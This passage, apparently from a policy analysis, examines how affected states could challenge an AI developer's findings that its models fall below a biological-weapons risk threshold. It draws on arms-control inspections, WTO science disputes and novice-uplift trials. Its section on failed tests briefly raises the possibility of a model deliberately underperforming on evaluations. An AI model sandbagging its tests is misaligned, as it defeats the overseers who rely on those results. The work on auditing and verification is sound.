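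There are several plausible explanations for why no government has used this right. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim that they have cleared it. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and can expect a request in return. Governments also have gentler options, such as inviting the treaty's experts onto their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018. The longer the right goes unused, the more drastic its first use will seem. Years ago, some officials and analysts were already worried that it would lose its credibility and stop deterring violations. Perhaps it deters violations so well that no government has needed to use it, but the lack of requests isn't enough to tell.

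An affected state would face much the same pressures and might also depend on the developer's models. Even an automatic right to inspection would not help if the government was afraid to use it.

Routine inspections might make a state's request for a review less of an accusation. Reviewers would examine a few below-threshold findings every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Choosing these findings at random is probably safer than starting with the ones developers call uncertain, such as the one on Mythos 5.1, because that would give developers a reason to sound more certain than they are.

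### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

States can abuse a procedure that is easy to use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, lets a member that suspects a violation call a meeting of the other members or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, after invading Ukraine, alleging that the United States was running a military biological program in Ukrainian laboratories. The US and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work and that American money helped keep dangerous pathogens secure. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons program there, and Western governments called the complaint disinformation meant to justify the war.

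The members' meeting ended in September without agreement. On November 2 Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members, including Norway and Kenya, abstained.

A government might likewise complain about an AI model to embarrass a rival or to get its own scientists close to the technology. The Security Council vote suggests that letting other governments vote on whether a complaint is serious would not work very well as a defense. Because so many members abstained, Russia's request would have failed under a rule like the test ban's but passed under one like the chemical treaty's, and neither result would have depended much on the quality of the evidence. The councils have different members, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

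Ukraine might even have been better off if neutral inspectors had gone in and reported what they found. Nobody with the authority to investigate did so, and Russia could keep repeating the charge.

Limiting what a hostile complainant can gain is probably more useful than trying to identify one in advance. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no citizen of the accusing or accused state can serve on the inspection team. The accuser can send an observer only if the accused agrees, although a refusal goes into the final report. The inspectorate keeps the detailed evidence and circulates a summary. With similar rules for AI, a complaining state would learn whether the finding was sound but very little about how to build the model.

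A state that complains about a model has to guess at evidence it cannot see, so it will sometimes be wrong even when its complaint is reasonable. It should pay the costs of a failed complaint only if it acted in bad faith.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA's best-known request for a special inspection grew out of its routine work. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material and said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel in only one campaign, in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste. In July they began to find that the two did not match, and that the plutonium did not fit the stated history of the fuel. North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency could not tell whether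 the difference was grams or kilograms.

The agency wanted samples from two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September but seen only the visible floor of a building that apparently had another level underground. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. On February 9, 1993, the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested access. The Board backed the request on February 25 and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which its agreement with the agency depended. A week later the agency offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples, but North Korea did not let them in.

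On April 1 the Board found that North Korea had broken its agreement and that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, but the Board did not find that North Korea had diverted any.

The Board reported the matter to the Security Council. On May 11 the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to urge North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, according to the United Nations. The Council imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its main reactor in return for energy aid. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In September 2022 the IAEA reported that it had not had access to any site in the country since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

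The agency has hardly used special inspections since. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), Olli Heinonen, who had just left his post as the agency's head of inspections, criticized its reluctance to request one even in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor three years earlier. He thought this reluctance was undermining the agency's authority. When officials make the request, other governments don't have to accuse anyone, but officials hesitate when they expect a government to refuse.

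The 1993 request was at least well founded, because the inspectors already had samples that contradicted North Korea's account. An AI reviewer without routine access would have no comparable evidence to justify a request.

### What reviewers would need from an AI developer

How much access reviewers need depends on the question they have to answer. To check whether a developer followed its own rules, they need its test plans, the results and the record of who approved the finding. To check whether the evidence supports the finding, they also need the unredacted report and the underlying test data. To decide whether the finding is correct, they need access to the model.

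Affected states would need the model in the form the developer tested, with its refusals switched off and the same tools available. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that one of the main difficulties is making sure evaluators have the right model. A developer could help by keeping a copy of the model and publishing its digital fingerprint with the finding, so that reviewers could later confirm they had the same one. Scher and Thiergart also describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's sensitive data to the other. They warn that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, but think physical access could often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Reviewers would therefore probably have to work in the developer's building.

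Transcripts matter most when a finding depends on people's impressions, as it did for Mythos 5.1. Other biologists could read the same conversations and decide whether they agree that these contain no expert-level ideas. Some conversations might contain dangerous advice, so only a few vetted reviewers should read them.

Reviewers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The record should show how many attempts they made, how long they spent, what tools and instructions they gave the model, and which tests they planned but never ran. If a model fails a task in all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures with no successes, the upper limit falls to about 1%. If a system card reports only that the model "did not succeed", readers cannot tell which case applies.

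Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as whether the team ran out of time or someone disagreed with the conclusion. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for many kinds of claim, and note that both have strong precedents. Reviewers should be able to speak to the testers without a manager present.

Even with this access, reviewers would have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers the company as a whole as well as individual models. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible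 yet. A complaint procedure that started next year could probably offer affected states something like AAL-2. Reviewers could then uncover a careless finding, but they might not be able to detect that a company had deliberately misled them.

Several methods from arms control would help protect a developer's secrets. Reviewers could read a random sample of transcripts rather than all of them. They could test the model without copying it and report only whether the results support the finding, much as chemical inspectors may have to report only whether a listed substance is present. IAEA officials can examine especially sensitive reactor designs on the government's premises, and reviewers could likewise read a developer's most confidential documents on the developer's premises. Logging off computers, another arms control method, would not work here because reviewers need the computers to examine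 the model and its records.

The chemical treaty's 84-hour limit would be far too short. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks for its study of AI research, so the test ban treaty's maximum of 130 days is a better guide.

Access could also come in stages, since inspectors under both treaties must begin with the least intrusive methods. Once the reviewers admitted a complaint, the developer would automatically have to show them its records. If the records did not settle the question, the reviewers could ask to test the model, and the member states could block the request only by a large majority. The records would presumably be enough to settle many complaints, so the host state would have less reason to fear that every objection would expose its most valuable technology to foreign scientists.

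### Inspection clauses in draft AI treaties

The most detailed inspection rules for AI come from people who want to stop the development of more powerful systems altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, would ban large training runs worldwide. A member country with a concern could demand an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection. If the request succeeded, the inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the agreement's council changed the limit.

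Scher and colleagues say they modeled their inspection procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, but they left out its voting rule. Their Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own companies. They argue that the arrangement reflects who actually has power over AI, and that a small council can act quickly. Both points are fair, and the two governments might not sign anything else. But the agreement would give an affected state only the right to request an inspection.

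A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more favorable to smaller countries. Its council would have 15 members, ten of them elected, and could approve an inspection by simple majority. Eight elected members could therefore approve one even if all five permanent members of the Security Council objected.

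Neither draft is designed for disputes over test results. Their inspectors would mostly look for hidden chips and forbidden training. Both drafts define a violation largely by how much computation a developer uses, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Both would also ban training on the scale of today's frontier models, so a dispute over Mythos 5.2 would hardly come up.

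Some clauses would be useful anyway. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could test permitted models and summarize the results for member states. No state would get access to another's model unless the owner agreed, so Malawi could benefit from an independent test without anyone having to trust it with the model. Under the companion draft, the inspecting agency could ask for the finished model and copies saved during training. Both drafts would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer those employees asylum. These protections might help an affected state more than any inspection right, since an employee who thinks the testers stopped too early can say so before anyone knows what to ask for.

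### What reviewers can infer from a refusal

A developer or its government may still refuse access. American rules for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention provide for refusals by the owners of private sites. If the owner consents, the inspection goes ahead under the treaty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Otherwise the government needs a warrant. An AI treaty would need similar laws in each host state, because a government cannot simply promise access to a company's files.

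Developers may refuse access for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, so a refusal can be weak evidence that a model is above the threshold. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that the developer would refuse access 90% of the time if it were above and 60% of the time if it were below, because it would worry about its trade secrets either way. A refusal should then raise the reviewers' estimate only to about 14%. If better protection for secrets cut the 60% refusal rate to 10%, a refusal should raise the estimate to 50%. These numbers are invented, but in general, protecting secrets better both reassures developers and makes a refusal stronger evidence that the model is above the threshold.

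International bodies have been cautious when states withhold records. In the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges declined to hold the refusal against it. They also said a state may rely more freely on indirect evidence when the proof is in territory another state controls. An affected state could make the same argument about records a developer holds.

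The IAEA Board's decision on North Korea is probably the best precedent for handling a refusal of access. The Board treated the refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate, and said separately what the agency could no longer verify. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the government every reasonable opportunity to provide more. If the Board finds that the agency is unable to verify, the government cannot take that finding to arbitration.

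Reviewers of an AI model could similarly declare a finding "unverified" and list what they had asked for, what they had received and why the difference mattered. METR did something like this informally when it flagged which of Anthropic's redactions were important. The label would not imply that anyone had lied, so it would be fair even if the US government had classified the records and the company had no choice. Reviewers would also not need to presume anything about the developer's motives if their question was whether the evidence rules out that the model has reached the threshold, because evidence they have not seen cannot rule that out.

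A harsher rule would presume that a model is above the threshold whenever its developer refuses to provide evidence. That would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but a hostile government could win a case by asking for something that no company could safely hand over. A better rule would let reviewers draw an inference against the developer only on the points the missing evidence would have settled, and only after they had offered a less intrusive way to see it. If Anthropic withheld the transcripts of its virology tests, for instance, the reviewers could disregard those tests and decide whether the remaining evidence was enough to support the finding.

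## Judging whether the science supports the finding

Once reviewers have a developer's records, they have to decide whether the evidence supports the finding. Few of them will be virologists, and the virologists they consult may disagree. World Trade Organization panels have had this problem since the 1990s. A panel usually consists of three trade specialists, and panels have had to judge research their members could not have done themselves in disputes over beef hormones and apple diseases. Most of the rules for this kind of review come from the WTO's permanent Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the panels until 2019, when it no longer had enough members to sit.

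### What the SPS Agreement requires

These disputes arise under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. A government may choose how much protection it wants, even if that exceeds international standards. But it must be able to justify each restriction scientifically, so that it can't use a health scare to keep out foreign competitors.

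Under Article 2.2, a government may not maintain a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence." Under Article 5.1, it must base the restriction on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances." Article 5.7 makes an exception for cases where scientists don't yet know enough. A government can then restrict a product provisionally, on four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
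- The government bases the restriction on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the restriction within a reasonable period.

Mercurio and Shao, two trade lawyers, argue that a government must meet all of these requirements. A government that was right to act at first may therefore lose the exception if it stops looking for better evidence.

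### Hormones in European beef

During the 1980s the European Communities (now the EU) banned meat from cattle fattened with any of six growth hormones, three natural and three synthetic. The United States and Canada complained and won before a WTO panel in 1997. The Appellate Body ruled on the appeal the next January in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

Europe argued that the panel should have deferred to its scientific judgment. The Appellate Body replied that a panel must make an "objective assessment of the facts," which is neither a fresh decision nor total deference. Panels are badly placed to redo a government's scientific work, but a panel that accepted whatever the government had concluded would not be assessing anything. The result is close to what earlier sections called reasonableness review. (Europe had asked for a "deferential reasonableness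 standard," and the Appellate Body refused, but Europe meant something weaker.)

Several parts of the ruling favored cautious governments. A risk assessment does not have to reflect the majority view among scientists, because a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources, especially if lives are at stake. The risk also does not have to reach any minimum size. The Appellate Body added that panels should consider that governments commonly take precautions when the possible damage is irreversible.

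Europe still lost, because the studies it cited did not show that hormone residues in meat cause cancer. Most had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not examine residues in meat. One expert told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, one of them from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body noted that this rate could mean up to 371 people in the EU. But it held that this one opinion could not outweigh the studies that had examined residues in meat, because the expert had not studied them.

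Europe also argued that some farmers would give too much of a hormone or inject it in the wrong place. The panel had dismissed this as a problem for law enforcement rather than science. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that a risk assessment concerns "the real world where people live and work and die," and that misuse can be part of it. But Europe hadn't assessed the misuse. For AI, the Appellate Body's sentence about the real world is probably the most useful in the case, since a finding on biological weapons is entirely about misuse.

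The ruling on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, is less encouraging. The United States and Canada told the panel that they had assessed its risks and approved it, but refused to hand over the studies, calling them proprietary and confidential. Europe had almost no evidence of its own and had chosen not to rely on Article 5.7. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Europe had no risk assessment for this hormone. An affected state that restricted a model without testing it could lose in the same way, even if the developer withheld its relevant test results.

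### American apples in Japan

The next important case concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards that met strict conditions, including repeated inspections and a 500-meter buffer zone. The United States replied that it exported only ripe, healthy-looking apples, which do not spread the disease. The panel agreed that the risk was negligible and found Japan's restrictions clearly disproportionate to it. The Appellate Body upheld the panel in 2003.

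Japan had argued in the alternative that the evidence was insufficient and that Article 5.7 therefore applied. This argument failed because scientists had studied fire blight for a very long time. Evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and some remaining uncertainty is not enough. A state worried about a new AI model would find it easier to show that the evidence is insufficient, since the model may be a few weeks old and may have been tested only by the developer's staff.

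Japan did better when it argued that unripe or infected apples could arrive through sorting errors or illegal shipments. The United States objected that its complaint covered only healthy apples. The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel could consider Japan's argument, because a defending government may raise any facts relevant to the dispute. By the same reasoning, a developer could not limit a dispute to how its model behaves with working safeguards if the other side had reason to think the safeguards would fail.

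### Four steps for checking a risk assessment

Europe commissioned new studies after losing the hormones case. In 2003 it made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for the other five. The United States and Canada were not persuaded and kept their retaliatory tariffs, so Europe brought a complaint of its own. The panel consulted six scientists and decided that the new assessment did not justify the permanent ban.

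On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) found that the panel had gone about this the wrong way. The panel had polled its experts and generally sided with the majority, or with whoever seemed most specific and best supported. It should have started from Europe's assessment and taken the following steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the restriction.
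2. Check that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it.
3. Check that the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusions is objective and coherent.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the restriction.

One dispute was over Europe's view that no amount of oestradiol is low enough to be harmless. The North Americans held the opposite view. One of the panel's experts, Vincent Cogliano, testified that neither view had been demonstrated and that they were "different assumptions that each party uses" to interpret the evidence. The Appellate Body said the panel should have considered whether this testimony showed that Europe's view had some scientific acceptance. It reversed the panel without deciding whether the ban was justified.

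Anthropic's theory that a shortage of experts is what prevents new biological weapons is also an assumption of this kind. A reviewer following the four steps could not reject it just because most of the biologists consulted preferred another theory. But the reviewer could ask whether any serious body of work supports it, and whether the company applied it consistently.

### How closely reviewers check expert judgment

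Australia banned New Zealand apples for about ninety years and lifted the ban only after losing at the WTO, according to Lewis (2011), in *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*. Its officials had assessed the danger from fire blight and a leaf-eating midge. They divided the route from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian one into steps, estimated a probability for each, using expert judgment where data were scarce, and combined the estimates. Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, called the assessment "riddled with scientific uncertainty."

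In 2010 the WTO Appellate Body rejected Australia's argument that each of these judgments should stand if it fell within the range that scientists would consider legitimate. It said panels should be lenient about the underlying science, because they are poorly equipped to redo it, but can be stricter about the reasoning, which includes expert judgment. An assessor may use expert judgment, but must document it, explain how the experts reached it and relate it to the available evidence. The Appellate Body added that a panel can review the intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. Australia had given no separate justification for its final figure, so there was nothing else to review.

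The panel had found the estimates unsupported for four of the eight steps by which fire blight could be imported, and New Zealand had not made its case on two others. Australia wanted the panel to show that each flaw was serious enough on its own, but the Appellate Body said it was enough that the flaws were serious when taken together.

The panel also objected to how Australia had converted words into numbers. Australia gave any event with a "negligible" chance of happening a probability between zero and one in a million, a range whose midpoint is one in two million. If a country imported 100 million apples a year (a round number, for illustration), an event with that midpoint chance per apple would happen about 50 times a year. The method therefore exaggerated the risk of events that were supposed to be negligible. An AI developer could instead understate a risk by calling a failure rate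 negligible without considering how many people will use the model.

The finding on Mythos 5.1 would be vulnerable to this kind of review because it rests mostly on red-teamers' impressions, which are intermediate expert judgments. A reviewer applying the Australian ruling would accept that experts had to make such judgments, but would ask for the transcripts, the scoring instructions, and an explanation of any conversation in which the model had done well. If the company had recorded only the red-teamers' verdicts, the reviewer could find the conclusion unsupported without assessing the model's ability.

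### Choosing and questioning experts

Under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement, a panel hearing a scientific dispute should seek advice from experts chosen in consultation with both sides. In the second hormones case, the panel collected candidates' résumés, publications and declarations of interest, and let the parties object. It then consulted the six scientists individually, though it could have formed them into a group that gave a single answer. Separate answers made it easier to see where the scientists disagreed.

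Two of the six scientists had helped run the UN's expert committee on food additives when it assessed some of the same hormones. Europe's new assessment criticized that committee's work as outdated, so the panel was asking them about criticism of their own conclusions. The panel thought their familiarity with the committee made them more useful. The Appellate Body called both highly qualified and said that experts can be expected to hold strong views, but it held that this familiarity raised justifiable doubts about their impartiality. It was less concerned about one scientist's funding from drug companies, because Europe had not shown that those companies had any connection to the hormones.

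Applied to AI, this would allow reviewers to consult a biologist who has done unrelated work for Google or who has publicly worried about AI and bioweapons. It would exclude one who helped Anthropic write the CB-2 threshold or who took part in the tests under review. That person could still testify about what the testers did. Because the field is so small, reviewers might have to pair virologists who have never worked on AI with people who know how to test models.

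The questions reviewers put to experts matter as much as the choice of experts. Reviewers who ask whether a model is dangerous invite the experts to take over the decision. Under the 2008 ruling, they should ask whether the evidence comes from sound work and whether it can support the conclusion. An expert may answer yes to both and still disagree with the developer. The disadvantage is that an expert who strongly suspects the developer is wrong, but can't fault the test, has no way to raise that suspicion. An affected state that wants an answer on whether the model is dangerous needs merits review, like that of the Espoo inquiry commissions.

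### Is the standard principled?

Peel, in *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef*, argues that the WTO cases never gave a strong reason for reviewing science this way. Drawing on research into the limits of risk assessment, Peel proposes that reviewers vary how closely they examine the science. This seems right for AI, because testing whether a model can write working code is much more settled science than judging whether it could guide a weapons program.

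The case law has a fairly modest rationale. The Appellate Body said that the standard of review must respect the division between the powers governments gave to the WTO and those they kept. A panel of three trade specialists is not qualified to decide whether oestradiol causes cancer, but it can recognise that a study of pills is weak evidence about the risk from eating beef. Reviewing the science leniently and the reasoning more strictly therefore matches what panels are able to do. It also prevents a government from escaping review by labelling every number "expert judgment".

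Scholars still disagree about how deferential the standard is in practice. Gruszczynski (2017), in *How Deep Should We Go?*, describes it as intrusive even after the Australian case, because panels examine the quality of the reasoning and the intermediate steps. This partly supports Peel, since a reviewer can be almost as strict or lenient as it likes while quoting the same paragraphs. An AI procedure could reduce reviewers' freedom by stating in advance which parts of a finding get close scrutiny.

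### Who loses when the evidence settles nothing

In all of these disputes, the challenger argued that a restriction was too strict, whereas an affected state would argue that a finding was too lenient. Many of the WTO's rules would then have the opposite of their intended effect.

In the food cases, the tolerance for minority science protects a government that wants to be careful with its people's health. If reviewers gave a developer the same latitude, the company could release a model because a few respected scientists thought it harmless, even if most of their colleagues were alarmed. The Appellate Body justified its tolerance partly by the danger to life, a reason that doesn't apply to a company that wants to use fewer safeguards. Reviewers of a below-threshold finding should probably require the developer to explain why credible dissenters are wrong, rather than let it choose the experts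 who agree with it.

The requirement of "sufficient scientific evidence" would also have to be reversed. Under Article 2.2 it applies to the restriction, so a restriction normally fails if the evidence is too thin, unless Article 5.7 allows it. An AI agreement with the same wording would leave most models on the market when little was known about them. To protect affected states, it would have to bar developers from maintaining a below-threshold finding without sufficient evidence. In a case like METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, which fell on both sides of the threshold, the company would win under the first rule and lose under the second on the same evidence.

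The complainant in a WTO dispute bears the initial burden of proof. It must make a prima facie case, presenting enough evidence and argument to win if the defender did not reply. The defender then has to answer. In the first hormones case, the panel put the burden on Europe from the start, and the Appellate Body reversed it on that point.

This works acceptably for food because exporters usually know their product. New Zealand knew its own apples and could go through Australia's published assessment step by step. Malawi would have only what Anthropic had published about Mythos 5.2, which would rarely be enough for a full prima facie case.

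Article 5.8 of the SPS Agreement already contains one remedy. A government whose exports suffer from a restriction can demand the reasons for it, and the Appellate Body observed that the answer may well help that government carry its burden of proof later. An affected state could have a similar right to the developer's reasons before it has to prove anything. The specific, plausible doubt it needed to file the complaint would then be enough to shift the burden to the developer, which holds the evidence and would have to show that the evidence supports the finding.

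Taken literally, a duty to prove that a model can't help make a weapon would put every model above the threshold, even very weak ones, because nobody can prove a negative. The Appellate Body faced a similar problem in the hormones case, since science can never show with certainty that a substance will never harm anyone. It held that this purely theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk a government should assess. A similar limit here would stop an affected state from winning just by saying that anything is possible. The developer would have to rule out a stated level of ability for a stated kind of user, with a stated degree of confidence.

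Putting the burden of proof on developers would lead reviewers to reject some correct findings. The rule is easier to defend if a developer that fails to meet this burden has to run more tests or keep some safeguards on for longer.

### Restricting the model first

An affected state could avoid much of this by acting as Europe did. Norway might ban the sale of Mythos 5.2 at home, or require extra safeguards, and publish a risk assessment explaining why. If the United States objected, it would have to bring the complaint, and reviewers would examine Norway's reasoning instead of Anthropic's.

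| | An exporter challenges a food ban | An affected state challenges a finding | A host state challenges an affected state's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose assessment do reviewers check? | The importing government's | The developer's | The affected state's |
| Who benefits from deference? | The importing government | The developer | The affected state |
| Who must make the first case? | The exporting government | The affected state | The host state |
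| Who knows most about the product? | Usually the exporter | The developer | The developer |

Under rules like those in the SPS Agreement, Norway could rely on a minority of qualified scientists, choose a high level of protection and include the risk of misuse. A provisional restriction modeled on Article 5.7 would suit it best. Norway would have to show that the evidence was insufficient and base the restriction on what was available, perhaps its own tests of the commercial version and outside reviews such as METR's. It would then have to keep asking Anthropic for more evidence and reconsider the restriction when Anthropic responded. A developer that refused to share its tests would prolong the restriction it opposed, roughly the reverse of what happened to Europe with melengestrol acetate.

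Norway could still lose, because the United States could propose a milder measure, such as stronger filters on biology questions, and argue that it would protect Norwegians equally well. Reviewers would have less reason to defer on that point. *Australia – Apples* (2010), a post on a trade law blog, quotes the Appellate Body's ruling that a panel's caution about deciding afresh is "misplaced" when the panel compares how well alternative measures would protect. Norway would therefore need good evidence about safeguards as well as about the model's abilities.

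The larger difficulty is that the SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI models. Its definitions limit it to pests and diseases of animals and plants, contaminants and disease-causing organisms in food, and diseases that people catch from animals, plants or their products. A lawyer might try to stretch this to a model that could help someone create a cattle disease, but restricting software is very different from imposing a quarantine. Other WTO agreements, on technical regulations or services, might apply, but their legal tests are different. Unless governments write new rules, the SPS cases are useful only as a template.

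A restriction also protects a country much less when the product is an AI model. An apple that never enters Australia can't infect an Australian orchard, but a Norwegian ban on Mythos 5.2, like the kill switch that Barbados wanted, would do nothing about a pathogen made with the model in another country. A ban would mainly be useful for forcing the host state and the developer to bring their evidence to a hearing, and that would probably take a market the size of the EU's.

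### What a failed test can show

Many below-threshold findings rest partly on tests that the model failed. Whether such a failure supports the finding is a question about reasoning, so reviewers would be entitled to check it closely even under the WTO approach, and some of that checking is simple arithmetic.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

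(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A developer that reports no successes in 30 attempts has therefore excluded a success rate of 20% but not one of 8%. Whether 8% matters depends on how often somebody could try. At a true rate of 10%, a person who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1%, fifty attempts would give a 39% chance. (Someone trying to build a weapon might not be able to tell which answer was the good one, and testing each in a laboratory would cost time and money, so these figures overstate the danger for some tasks.)

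The formula also assumes that the test resembled real use. Running the same badly worded prompt three hundred times gives a precise success rate for that prompt only. If all the attempts shared a fault, such as a missing software tool or a model that was deliberately underperforming, more attempts would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Reviewers would want to see varied approaches by different testers, and at least one comparable task on which the same setup succeeded.

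Running 3,000 attempts at an automated test may take an afternoon. Trials with people cost far more, but they come closer to measuring what matters, which is how much a model helps someone do laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off.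 Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

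This result does not prove that AI did not help, though a developer might well cite it as proof. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices about a quarter as likely to finish, and also with AI making them more than two and a half times as likely. Since 6.6% finished without AI, the upper end of the interval would mean a completion rate of about 17% with it.

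The interval is this wide because hardly anyone finished. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both sets of figures imply that AI would slightly more than double the completion rate, and a doubling lies inside the interval. So the trial did not rule out the relative effect that people had expected, although both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted.

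Hong and colleagues calculated afterward how likely the trial was to detect effects of different sizes. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

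The smaller results tend to favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so improvements much larger than 2.62-fold are unlikely for novices using these models. A fair reviewer would give weight to this evidence against the more dramatic claims about what AI could do for an amateur in 2025.

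*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a second trial from the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible, because an AI model can answer a question about cell culture but can't do the physical work. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer that cited only the laboratory trial would be using evidence selectively, as would an affected state that cited only the computer-based one.

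Norway could also object if Anthropic cited the laboratory trial to defend its finding on Mythos 5.2. The trial tested beginners, while CB-2 is about replacing rare experts in developing a new weapon. The models dated from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A reviewer could treat the trial much as the Appellate Body treated Europe's cancer studies, as sound science that does not address the particular risk in dispute.

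## Deadlines, and whether release waits for the review

Anthropic placed Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 below CB-2 between June and November 2026, on average about two and a half months apart. METR needed about eleven weeks with the company's data for its study of AI research, so a review of similar depth that started when one model was released would end at about the time of the next release. The Bystroe inquiry took nearly 23 months, long enough for nine new models at Anthropic's recent pace.

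A late ruling still has some value, because old models often stay on sale and the next finding may rely on the same tests. How much it can change depends on how the developer released the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. (Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.)

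An affected state also tends to hear about a finding too late. Anthropic publishes its system cards alongside the models they describe, so by the time Norway could read the finding and object, the model would already be released. If release is to wait for a review, other states need to see the finding in draft. European data protection authorities already share draft decisions with each other.

### How European regulators object to each other's drafts

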